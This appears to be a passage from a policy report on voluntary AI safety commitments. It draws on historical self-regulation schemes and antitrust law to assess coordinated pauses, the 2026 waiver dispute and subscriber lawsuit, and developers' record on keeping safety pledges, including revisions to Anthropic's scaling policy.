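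The next table combines the companies' reports from three IIHS publications: *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020), *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) and *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

| Year to August | Companies that had reached the target | Companies below 50% | General Motors | Fiat Chrysler (later Stellantis) |
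|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 | 5 | 29% | 10% |
| 2020 | 10 | 5 | 47% | 14% |
| 2021 | 12 | 1 | 58% | 43% |
| 2022 | 15 | 0 | 73% | 96% |
| 2023 | 20 | 0 | 98% | 96% (2022 figure) |

All 20 carmakers kept the promise, though several left it very late. Naming the laggards probably helped, and so did demand from buyers. IIHS and the magazine publisher Consumer Reports both counted the brakes in their car ratings, so fitting them helped a company sell its cars.

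The effect of the pledge itself is harder to measure, because almost the whole market signed and there is again no comparison group. Tesla and Volvo were also already fitting the brakes to all their cars by 2019. IIHS expected the pledge to prevent 42,000 crashes by 2025, but any such estimate depends on a guess about how quickly carmakers would have fitted the brakes without it.

The promise was also modest, since a braking system passed if it cut the car's speed by 10 miles per hour in a test at 12 or 25 miles per hour. By the end of 2022, so many systems did well on the IIHS test that the test no longer separated good ones from bad ones. Companies had until the production year starting in September 2025 to equip heavier pickups and vans, and they could meet that target on their overall average. In 2023, General Motors had equipped just 6% of its vehicles in that class.

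NHTSA decided that the pledge wasn't enough, because most deaths and injuries happen at speeds above those it covered. Congress had ordered the agency in 2021 to write a binding rule, and it did so in 2024. New cars would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and detect pedestrians in the dark, starting in September 2029. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year and cost $354 million a year.

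The carmakers had kept the pledge, but they fought the rule. Their trade association sued in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). The association said the rule was practically impossible to meet with available technology (Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*). On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031.

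The carmakers may be right. In 2024 NHTSA cited tests in which many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided collisions, even at higher speeds than its existing tests required. It now cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. Either way, the carmakers' perfect record on a fairly cheap promise was a poor guide to how they would react to an expensive requirement.

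### The codes of 1933

When an industry's pledge is weak, the state can enforce whatever the industry agrees to. The United States tried this during the Depression. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933, trade associations drafted "codes of fair competition" for their industries. Once the President approved a code, it bound every company in the trade, including those that had opposed it, and antitrust law did not apply. The National Recovery Administration (NRA) oversaw more than 500 codes in under two years.

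The first code, for cotton mills, set a minimum wage and a 40-hour week, banned employing children under 16 and limited how many hours a mill could run its machines. On paper, a mill owner who wanted shorter hours no longer had to worry that competitors would refuse to shorten theirs. Many other codes also set minimum prices or banned sales below cost, which had much less to do with protecting workers.

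Companies soon began evading the rules. Some employers paid the legal wage and took part of it back in cash, or reclassified experienced workers as learners. Sellers gave secret discounts. Complaints came in faster than the NRA could investigate them, and the government took few cases to court, partly because its lawyers feared that judges would strike down the whole law. Companies that had complied then saw rivals cheat without being punished. In the lumber industry, so many sellers ignored the minimum prices that the NRA suspended those prices in December 1934.

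Small firms complained instead that the codes favored larger companies, which usually had the most influence over the committees that wrote and ran them. Many small firms stayed in business only by charging less. In 1934 a review board led by the lawyer Clarence Darrow agreed that the codes were helping big companies at the expense of small ones. That year Jacob Maged, a tailor in Jersey City, went to jail for charging 35 cents to press a suit when New Jersey's version of the code set a minimum of 40.

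The codes ended with a case against the Schechter brothers, who ran a poultry business in Brooklyn. Prosecutors had charged them with breaking the live poultry code's wage and hour rules, letting customers pick out individual chickens, and selling one that was unfit to eat. On 27 May 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out their convictions. It held that Congress had given away its power to make laws without setting real limits on how the President and the trade associations used it, and that the brothers' local business lay beyond the federal government's power over trade between states. All the codes lost their force, about three weeks before the Act was due to expire.

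Congress soon revived the main labour provisions through legislation. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a national minimum wage, restricted child labour and led to the 40-hour week. Versions of these rules still apply, while most of the price rules disappeared. The NRA is therefore a good argument against letting the leading companies write whatever they like into an industry standard, and against making far more rules than anyone can enforce, but a poor argument against giving such a standard the force of law.

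### The brokers' regulator

Investment bankers kept a voluntary version of their code after the Schechter decision, and in 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which let associations of brokers register with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the next year. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

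Membership was optional at first, but the 1938 law gave firms a strong reason to join by letting members deny non-members the discounts that dealers gave each other. A firm that stayed out had to trade on the same terms as the general public. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for most firms that deal with the public. FINRA now covers about 3,200 firms.

FINRA writes rules, examines its members and can demand their records and testimony. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and bar individuals from the business. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million over outages and misleading information, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million more.

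FINRA relies on the threat of expulsion to enforce these fines. A federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that it can't sue to collect a fine from a firm that refuses to pay. A firm that wants to stay in business pays anyway, but a firm that has already been expelled, like the one in the 2011 case, has much less reason to.

The SEC supervises FINRA. It has to approve most FINRA rules and may change them, and a firm that loses its case inside FINRA can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. This supervision helps protect FINRA from the constitutional problem that ended the NRA codes. But in November 2024 a federal appeals court held that, even with this supervision, FINRA probably can't expel a firm until the SEC has had a chance to review the decision.

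Supervision has also mattered because self-regulators go easy on their own members. In 1994 two finance professors noticed in public price data that dealers in many leading Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at customers' expense. The NASD, a self-regulator, was supposed to police those dealers. The SEC, a public regulator, investigated, censured the NASD in 1996 for failing to do so, and made it spend $100 million on better enforcement.

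Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modeled their planned AI standards body on FINRA, but it would have no government oversight, according to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The table shows which parts of FINRA a purely private body could and couldn't reproduce.

| Power | FINRA | A private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Compelling membership | The law requires most firms that deal with the public to join | Developers join if they want to, and can resign |
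| Inspection | Members must hand over records and testify | Possible by contract, for members only |
| Fines | A firm that won't pay can lose the right to trade | Only if members agreed to them, and courts may refuse to enforce a fine that looks like a punishment |
| Expulsion | Usually ends the firm's business with the public | The developer carries on without the badge |
| Review by a public body | The SEC, then the courts | None, unless the founders arrange it |
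| Protection from antitrust suits | Considerable, because the SEC supervises | Little |

Inspection is the easiest power for an AI industry body to copy from other industries, and it would be useful. Expulsion would be a weak threat, because the developer most likely to deserve it would lose the least by leaving. A private body could partly make up for this if insurers required membership, as nuclear insurers reportedly do with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. But the body couldn't stop a well-funded developer from releasing a model.

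### Does self-regulation need a threat?

Many people who study industry self-regulation think that industries police themselves properly only when they fear that the government will do it for them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the usual example. King and Lenox suggest more cautiously, as a hypothesis for others to test, that a scheme may need explicit penalties from "informed outsiders", such as a public regulator or an independent certifier.

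Responsible Care also began under a threat of regulation, which complicates the simple idea that such a threat is enough to make self-regulation work. Chemical Processing mentions the view that the industry was trying to head off "an avalanche of regulation" after Bhopal. The threat was enough to create the programme, but members' pollution fell no faster than non-members'. The threat of a new law gives an industry a reason to look responsible as a group, but each member can still leave the effort to the others.

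The NRC's threat worked differently because the agency could close one badly run reactor and leave the rest alone. This is probably the most important difference between the two schemes. The utilities also barely competed with each other, and an owner whose reactor melted down would lose a very expensive plant.

Some companies may do their share even without individual penalties. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite theoretical work in which a core group cuts pollution to keep a programme credible while others free-ride. The agreement among three of five developers in the game-theory example follows the same logic. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that Responsible Care seemed to reduce pollution at a small subset of plants but to increase it at a much larger subset.

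A regulator in the background isn't enough either if it depends on the industry for its ideas. Offshore drilling had such a regulator before Deepwater Horizon. For years the American Petroleum Institute resisted the regulator's attempts to make every company show that it had a complete safety management system, and the requirement came only after the blowout. Even so, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the oil spill commission thought that public inspectors could never match the industry's technical knowledge, and that a body like INPO should supplement strong public regulation. AI developers have a similar knowledge advantage over any government.

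None of this proves that self-regulation works only under threat. Nobody can know how INPO would have performed without the NRC, and INPO is famous partly because it seems to have succeeded. Better statistics on AI developers are unlikely to settle the question. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain in a footnote that in industries with a few large companies, nearly all of them tend to join a scheme at once, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. Researchers could study Responsible Care because the chemical industry had more than a thousand companies and a database of the emissions they were legally required to report. Frontier AI has five leading developers and no comparable database.

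If the narrower explanation is right, a general warning that Congress might regulate AI will get developers to found a standards body but do little to make any one of them obey its standards. To make them obey, a public agency would need the power to stop a particular developer from releasing a particular model, and the body's inspectors would need to be willing to ask the agency to use that power.

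## What competition law allows rival developers to agree

Developers can bind themselves to a common standard only if the law allows them to agree on one. In the United States, the main obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business deal restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints.

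Judges assess most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But a few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means judges will not consider any justification for them. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output usually fall into this group.

Rivals can raise prices by agreeing to limit output, even if they don't agree on prices. If the only five bakeries in a town agree to bake half as much bread, they can charge more for each loaf. An agreement among AI developers to train fewer models, or release them later, limits what customers can buy in much the same way, so subscribers might pay the same monthly fee for an older model.

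Courts sometimes make exceptions to automatic illegality. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football, the Supreme Court used the rule of reason because teams can't play at all without agreeing on some rules. But it struck down the limits, so an agreement that isn't automatically illegal can still be unlawful.

Customers harmed by an illegal agreement can claim three times their loss. Suppose a slowdown made ten million $20-a-month subscriptions worth 5% less for a year. Customers would lose $120 million and could claim $360 million, and they could collect all of it from any one company in the agreement. State attorneys general can also sue, and the Justice Department can prosecute executives.

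No court has yet ruled on an agreement to slow AI development. Lawyers have to predict the outcome from cases about other industries.

### Safety as a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competing on price would lead to careless design and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition produces better goods and services, and judges couldn't reverse that for one profession. The justices added that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can do serious harm if badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would undo much of the law.

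Felstead (2026) suggests in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. The second reason is weak, since people who drive over a badly designed bridge didn't hire the engineer either. The size of the possible harm and the scope of the rule are better distinctions. The engineers' ban covered every project, however simple, while a pause could be limited to models that had failed a test for dangerous capabilities.

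Developers could defend a standard more easily if they could show that it helps competition. A common safety test, for instance, lets customers compare models on safety, which they couldn't otherwise judge. That argument is much harder to make for a pause. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the engineers' case may bar courts from weighing safety against lost competition. The expert also worries that if courts accepted safety as an excuse, companies would soon offer other social goals as excuses too.

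### From sharing warnings to a joint pause

The legal risk grows as developers move from telling each other about dangers to agreeing on what they will build.

**Sharing threat information** is the safest form of cooperation. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, said that companies could usually exchange technical details of cyberattacks. They distinguished this from exchanging information about prices, output or business plans. AI developers could probably share reports of misuse, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques on the same basis, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq.

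**Joint testing** carries somewhat more risk, because a developer that tests a rival's unreleased model can learn what the rival is about to sell and when. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, but they tested only publicly available ones. A third party could remove much of this risk by running the tests and reporting only the safety results.

**Common standards** are usually judged under the rule of reason, but companies can use them to shut out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote at its annual meeting against approving plastic conduit. They won by four votes. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against one of the makers, even though the association was respected and many governments adopted its code. A developer that packed a committee writing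 AI tests to block a rival's cheaper method could face similar liability.

A shared auditor that can trigger pauses and a formal pausing agreement carry the most risk under competition law. Both appear in coordinated pausing, a scheme Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training and releasing it. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models. They resume once the danger has been investigated and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

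Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines the four versions of this scheme:

- **Voluntary pausing.** Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure. This raises little antitrust concern because there is no agreement.
- **A mutual auditor.** Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to pause when the auditor tells it to, even if the model that failed belongs to a rival. No developer has a contract with another, but one company's failed test still stops another's work. Objective tests that leave the auditor no discretion would strengthen the argument for the rule of reason.
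- **A pausing agreement.** The developers sign a contract with one another. A court could easily see this as an output restriction and condemn it without hearing about safety.
- **A legal requirement.** The developers pause because the law tells them to, which doesn't violate antitrust law.

In his 2026 article, Felstead points out that for a pause to be effective, developers need a firm commitment, a duty to notify one another, a way to verify compliance and consequences for cheating. He notes that a plaintiff could use each of these to prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Without them, the developers could say that each had independently decided to slow down, but they would have little reason to trust one another.

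This matters most if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where they need penalties to keep one another from cheating. In an assurance game, they might not need penalties. Each could admit embedded evaluators on its own initiative and let them publish whether it was slowing down, and the others could read the reports and decide independently how to respond. Courts generally don't find an agreement when competitors merely watch and respond to one another. If the developers did make an agreement, its written terms could also help their defence, because an independent auditor, a precise trigger and an end date would be the best evidence that they had restricted no more than safety required.

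Even a conditional commitment carries some legal risk. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, told investors that the company would raise prices but would return to a price war if its only competitor kept pursuing its customers. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. Anthropic made a statement with a similar structure in June 2026, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The FTC would find it harder to argue that this statement had no legitimate purpose, since Anthropic was addressing a public danger and calling for a wider debate.

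### When rivals agree to hold safety back

Competitors can also use technical cooperation to avoid spending money on safety. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued America's four main carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay pollution controls. The companies had agreed to share pollution-control patents without royalties, and the government said they had also agreed not to compete to install the equipment first. According to the complaint, they told California in 1964 that exhaust controls couldn't be ready before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices made by independent companies, the carmakers found that they could fit their own to the 1966 models.

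The carmakers settled that autumn through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial, so no court ever tested the allegations. The companies admitted nothing, but promised not to obstruct the development of pollution controls and to let outsiders use their patents.

In July 2021 the European Commission found that Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler had broken competition law by colluding over the cleaning of diesel exhaust. It fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million, while Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. For more than five years, the companies had held technical meetings about AdBlue, a liquid that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from exhaust. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and assured each other that none would clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do so. It was the first time the Commission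 had punished a cartel that restricted only technical development, without fixing prices or dividing up markets.

The Commission accepted the carmakers' work on a standard AdBlue filler neck, which made the technology easier to use, and on common quality requirements for the liquid. It objected to their understanding about the legal minimum because that took away each company's reason to outdo the others.

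The same line could separate good and bad agreements among AI developers. If they agreed to give outside testers at least three weeks with every new model, any of them could still allow six and advertise it. But if they agreed on exactly three weeks, that would also protect them from a more careful rival. A blanket exemption for "safety cooperation" could cover both kinds of agreement, and officials would have trouble telling them apart if the meetings were secret.

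### The waiver dispute of 2026

When Amodei called for pacing on 12 September, he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The government wouldn't have to take part in the talks. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes the request as covering discussion of joint limits on the pace of development, which goes well beyond sharing reports of cyberattacks.

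Altman welcomed federal safety rules but didn't think OpenAI needed to wait for an exemption before starting work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had already spent several weeks working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that he compared this to airlines helping one another with safety.

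Antitrust officials, past and present, mostly rejected the waiver. Mondaq collected their responses:

- **Andrew Ferguson**, the FTC's chair, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors.
- **Stanley Woodward**, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered a meeting to any leading developer with a concern.
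- **Lina Khan**, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, argued that existing laws already covered dangerous and defective products.
- **Jonathan Kanter**, a former head of the antitrust division, said that AI companies didn't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law didn't prohibit legitimate work together on safety.

Kanter and Altman are probably right that developers can share warnings and run tests together without an exemption. But that doesn't address Amodei's harder request for a joint limit on progress, which is the kind of agreement antitrust officials are trained to prevent. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

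Neither agency could have granted a full waiver, because officials can promise not to sue but only Congress can stop customers from suing. In mid-September Woodward said no developer had asked for a meeting, but the companies did approach both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

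On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down together and that this would make subscriptions less valuable.

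The plaintiffs accept that any one company may slow down on its own, as The Indian Express explains. They also do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety.

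The plaintiffs first have to show there was an agreement. Their evidence includes the other chief executives' public support for Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and the July statement by AI company staff. An illegal agreement doesn't have to be written down, but supporting an essay is different from agreeing to do what it proposes. The plaintiffs also have to show a loss, which means comparing today's models with the ones that faster competition would have produced.

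A ruling in the same court suggests that such claims can at least survive the early stages. On 14 November Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss a suit accusing Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of jointly restricting the supply of memory chips. The companies said they had merely watched each other like hawks, but Wise replied that the allegations were "more akin to hawks flying in formation", as The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026) reported. The AI subscribers so far have less evidence than those plaintiffs, who could point to simultaneous production cuts and to prices that had risen 171.8% in a year.

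SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let it separate, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That procedural decision didn't settle whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

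### Do safety standards protect the leading companies?

Ferguson's remark about moats repeats an older complaint. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The Indian Express reported that after Amodei's September essay, the French developer Mistral said some established companies were seeking regulation "designed to favour them over competitors".

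Safety rules can put smaller developers at a disadvantage because the cost of complying is often fixed. If testing a model costs $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends a thousandth of its revenue on the test, while a start-up with $40 million spends half. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. Developers of open-weight models have a further problem because they can't withdraw a model after people have downloaded it.

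Companies may also influence their evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator might hesitate to report bad news if it could lose a contract that large. Paying evaluators from a common fund and having a public body choose them would weaken this incentive.

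Amodei acknowledges the accusation of regulatory capture and says that Anthropic has supported regulation in spite of it. A company seeking protection from competitors would say the same, so his statement is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. A better test is which companies a rule would hold back. A limit on how fast the most capable models improve would mainly restrict the leaders and give Mistral time to catch up. An expensive licence for every new model would hold back Mistral more than the leaders. Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small companies by applying a rule only above a certain level of capability or spending.

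Amodei's plan would slow the leading developers, but as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out, it also calls for tighter controls on chip exports and on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Those controls would hold back Chinese competitors. They may be justified on security grounds, but they make it harder to argue that the plan offers Anthropic no commercial advantage.

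A standard can protect the public even when the leading companies support it to protect themselves. The sensible response is to keep those companies from controlling the standard and to give smaller developers a way to challenge it.

### Ways to make cooperation lawful

| Route | Who has to act | Protection | Would it cover a joint pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | The department says it doesn't intend to sue | Only if the department approves |
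| New guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | Federal enforcers explain what they will accept | Only if the guidelines include it |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Developers, by notifying both agencies | Rule of reason, and no triple damages | Probably not, without an amendment |
| New exemption | Congress | Bars antitrust claims within its terms | If Congress includes it |
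| Legal mandate | Congress | Developers obey a law and need no private agreement | Yes |

A business review letter is the quickest of these to request. A developer describes its plan, and the Justice Department replies that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. The last answer could leave the company worse off than before it asked, and Felstead gives this as one reason developers hadn't used the procedure. Even after a favourable letter, the department can change its mind and private plaintiffs can still sue. During the pandemic in 2020, the agencies aimed to answer urgent health-related requests within a week, and AI developers would need a similarly fast response.

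Guidelines would help more companies at once. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines, over Ferguson's dissent. Under those guidelines, they presumed that a joint research project was lawful if at least three other independent research efforts could replace it. With five leading developers, a project between two might have qualified, but one among all five would not have. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents asked them to protect AI safety work. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption, and many of them favoured some kind of guidance. Courts may find guidelines persuasive, but they don't have to follow them.

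The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects many joint research projects. If developers notify the agencies of a qualifying project, plaintiffs can recover only their actual loss, so the $360 million in the earlier example would fall to $120 million. Joint work on safety tests would probably qualify. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict what members sell, so it probably wouldn't cover a pause. Felstead suggests amending the Act to allow restrictions that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

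Congress could instead write a new exemption, as it did in 2015 to let companies share information about cybersecurity threats. A similar exemption for sharing information about AI risks would be fairly easy to justify, but one that also covered limits on development could protect an ordinary cartel. Under the Defense Production Act, the President can already approve voluntary agreements between companies that serve national defence, and companies that follow them get a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate, and a President might be able to use it for an AI safety agreement too.

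A legal mandate is the cleanest solution, as Felstead argues, because developers that stop when a statute requires it haven't conspired with anyone. Developers can also campaign for the statute together. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that competitors generally don't break the Sherman Act by jointly asking for legislation, even legislation that would hurt their rivals.

States have a narrower version of this power. A state can shield private companies from federal antitrust law if it clearly intends to displace competition and actively supervises what they do. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied this protection to North Carolina's dental board, which was controlled by practising dentists and had ordered cheaper teeth whiteners who weren't dentists to stop work. A pacing framework that developers negotiated among themselves under New York law would therefore need state officials with the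 power to reject its terms.

An American exemption wouldn't bind the European Commission, which can fine companies based anywhere for agreements that restrict competition in Europe. Developers that sell their models there would also need the Commission's approval, or at least a clear idea of what it would accept.

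## Whether AI developers have kept earlier safety promises

Antitrust law doesn't stop a developer from making safety promises of its own, and the leading developers have made many since 2023. Outsiders could enforce almost none of them. Developers have mostly kept their promises to test models and publish documents, though often late. They have been much less willing to stay bound by promises to halt work. Yet in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic halted or delayed some of their most valuable work, though nobody could have forced them to.

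### Three joint pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments included letting outsiders test new models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft, and reporting publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

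Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it considered intolerable. If it couldn't keep a model's risk below that level, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". But each company set its own level, so it could avoid having to stop by setting the level high.

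Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, signed in Seoul. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a similar pledge at home. Singer (2025) found in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that some of its wording was identical to the Seoul text. The Chinese companies also promised to test their models for severe threats and to be open about the models' limitations. They went further than the Seoul signatories on data security and open-source models, but didn't promise to set red lines. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive while Beijing was relying on AI to revive the economy.

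The Chinese pledge has government backing. A think tank under the industry ministry announced it, and an industry alliance guided by the same ministry led the effort. The alliance's earlier recommendations became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company may therefore see a voluntary pledge as a sign that a law is coming, which is a better reason to comply than most of the Seoul signatories had.

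### Scoring the companies

In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 companies on the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and gave credit only for behaviour that companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

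A company that scores zero here may have excellent security and sensibly decline to describe it. Another can score well by describing a procedure that its staff skip when they are in a hurry. The scores are therefore better evidence of how much outsiders can check than of how safely a company behaves. The researchers recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

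The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts judged eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Zhipu (now Z.ai), Meta and DeepSeek a D. Alibaba was last with a D−. No company got better than a D on "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

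These grades measure how good a company's practices are, whether or not it promised them, so a company that promised very little and kept every promise would still fail. The panel also had to rely on what companies chose to reveal, and its grades predate the pauses of 2026.

Some lapses are clear without a rubric. xAI had only a draft safety framework by the Seoul deadline, and it published the final version about three months after the date it had set itself. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians called the delay a breach of the Seoul commitments, but Google disputed this.

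OpenAI did less well at keeping its promise of computing power for safety research. In July 2023 the company said it would spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported the next year that the team doing this work never received close to that amount, and OpenAI disbanded the team within a year of the announcement. The promise included a clear figure, but outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was meeting it until former employees talked to reporters. In 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

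### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's central promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its safety procedures. That version allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly developing AI.

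After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and admitted some small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed testing, which is plausible, but the change also made it much harder to miss the deadline again.

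The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, dates each later revision.

| Effective date | Main change |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Less specific rules for testing, and more time between tests |
| 31 March 2025 | No more commitment to define the next safety level's tests in advance |
| 14 May 2025 | Security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model |
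| 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the general promise to pause |
| 2 April 2026 | A statement that Anthropic may still pause when the policy doesn't require it |
| 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company, can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 26 May 2026 | A new definition of dangerous help with biological and chemical weapons |
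| 8 July 2026 | A new definition of automated research, and fewer staff guaranteed unredacted risk reports |

Anthropic's old promise to pause was narrower than many people thought. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required stronger safeguards for any model that reached a dangerous level of capability. If these weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same protection. If it had neither, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until security was good enough. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, also an employee, decided whether the safeguards were adequate.

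A footnote in the same version contained an exception for competition. Anthropic wrote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival reached a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. This exception predated 2026 and was broader than the 2023 exception for a rogue-state emergency. Still, the default was to stop, and the company would have had to justify an exception in public.

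The February 2026 rewrite reversed that default. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The requirement to show that the most dangerous models are safe is now among the recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development and release in two situations:

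- **Anthropic is well ahead.** It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **All its close competitors are careful.** There is strong evidence that every developer with such a model, or close to having one, can make that strong argument. Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

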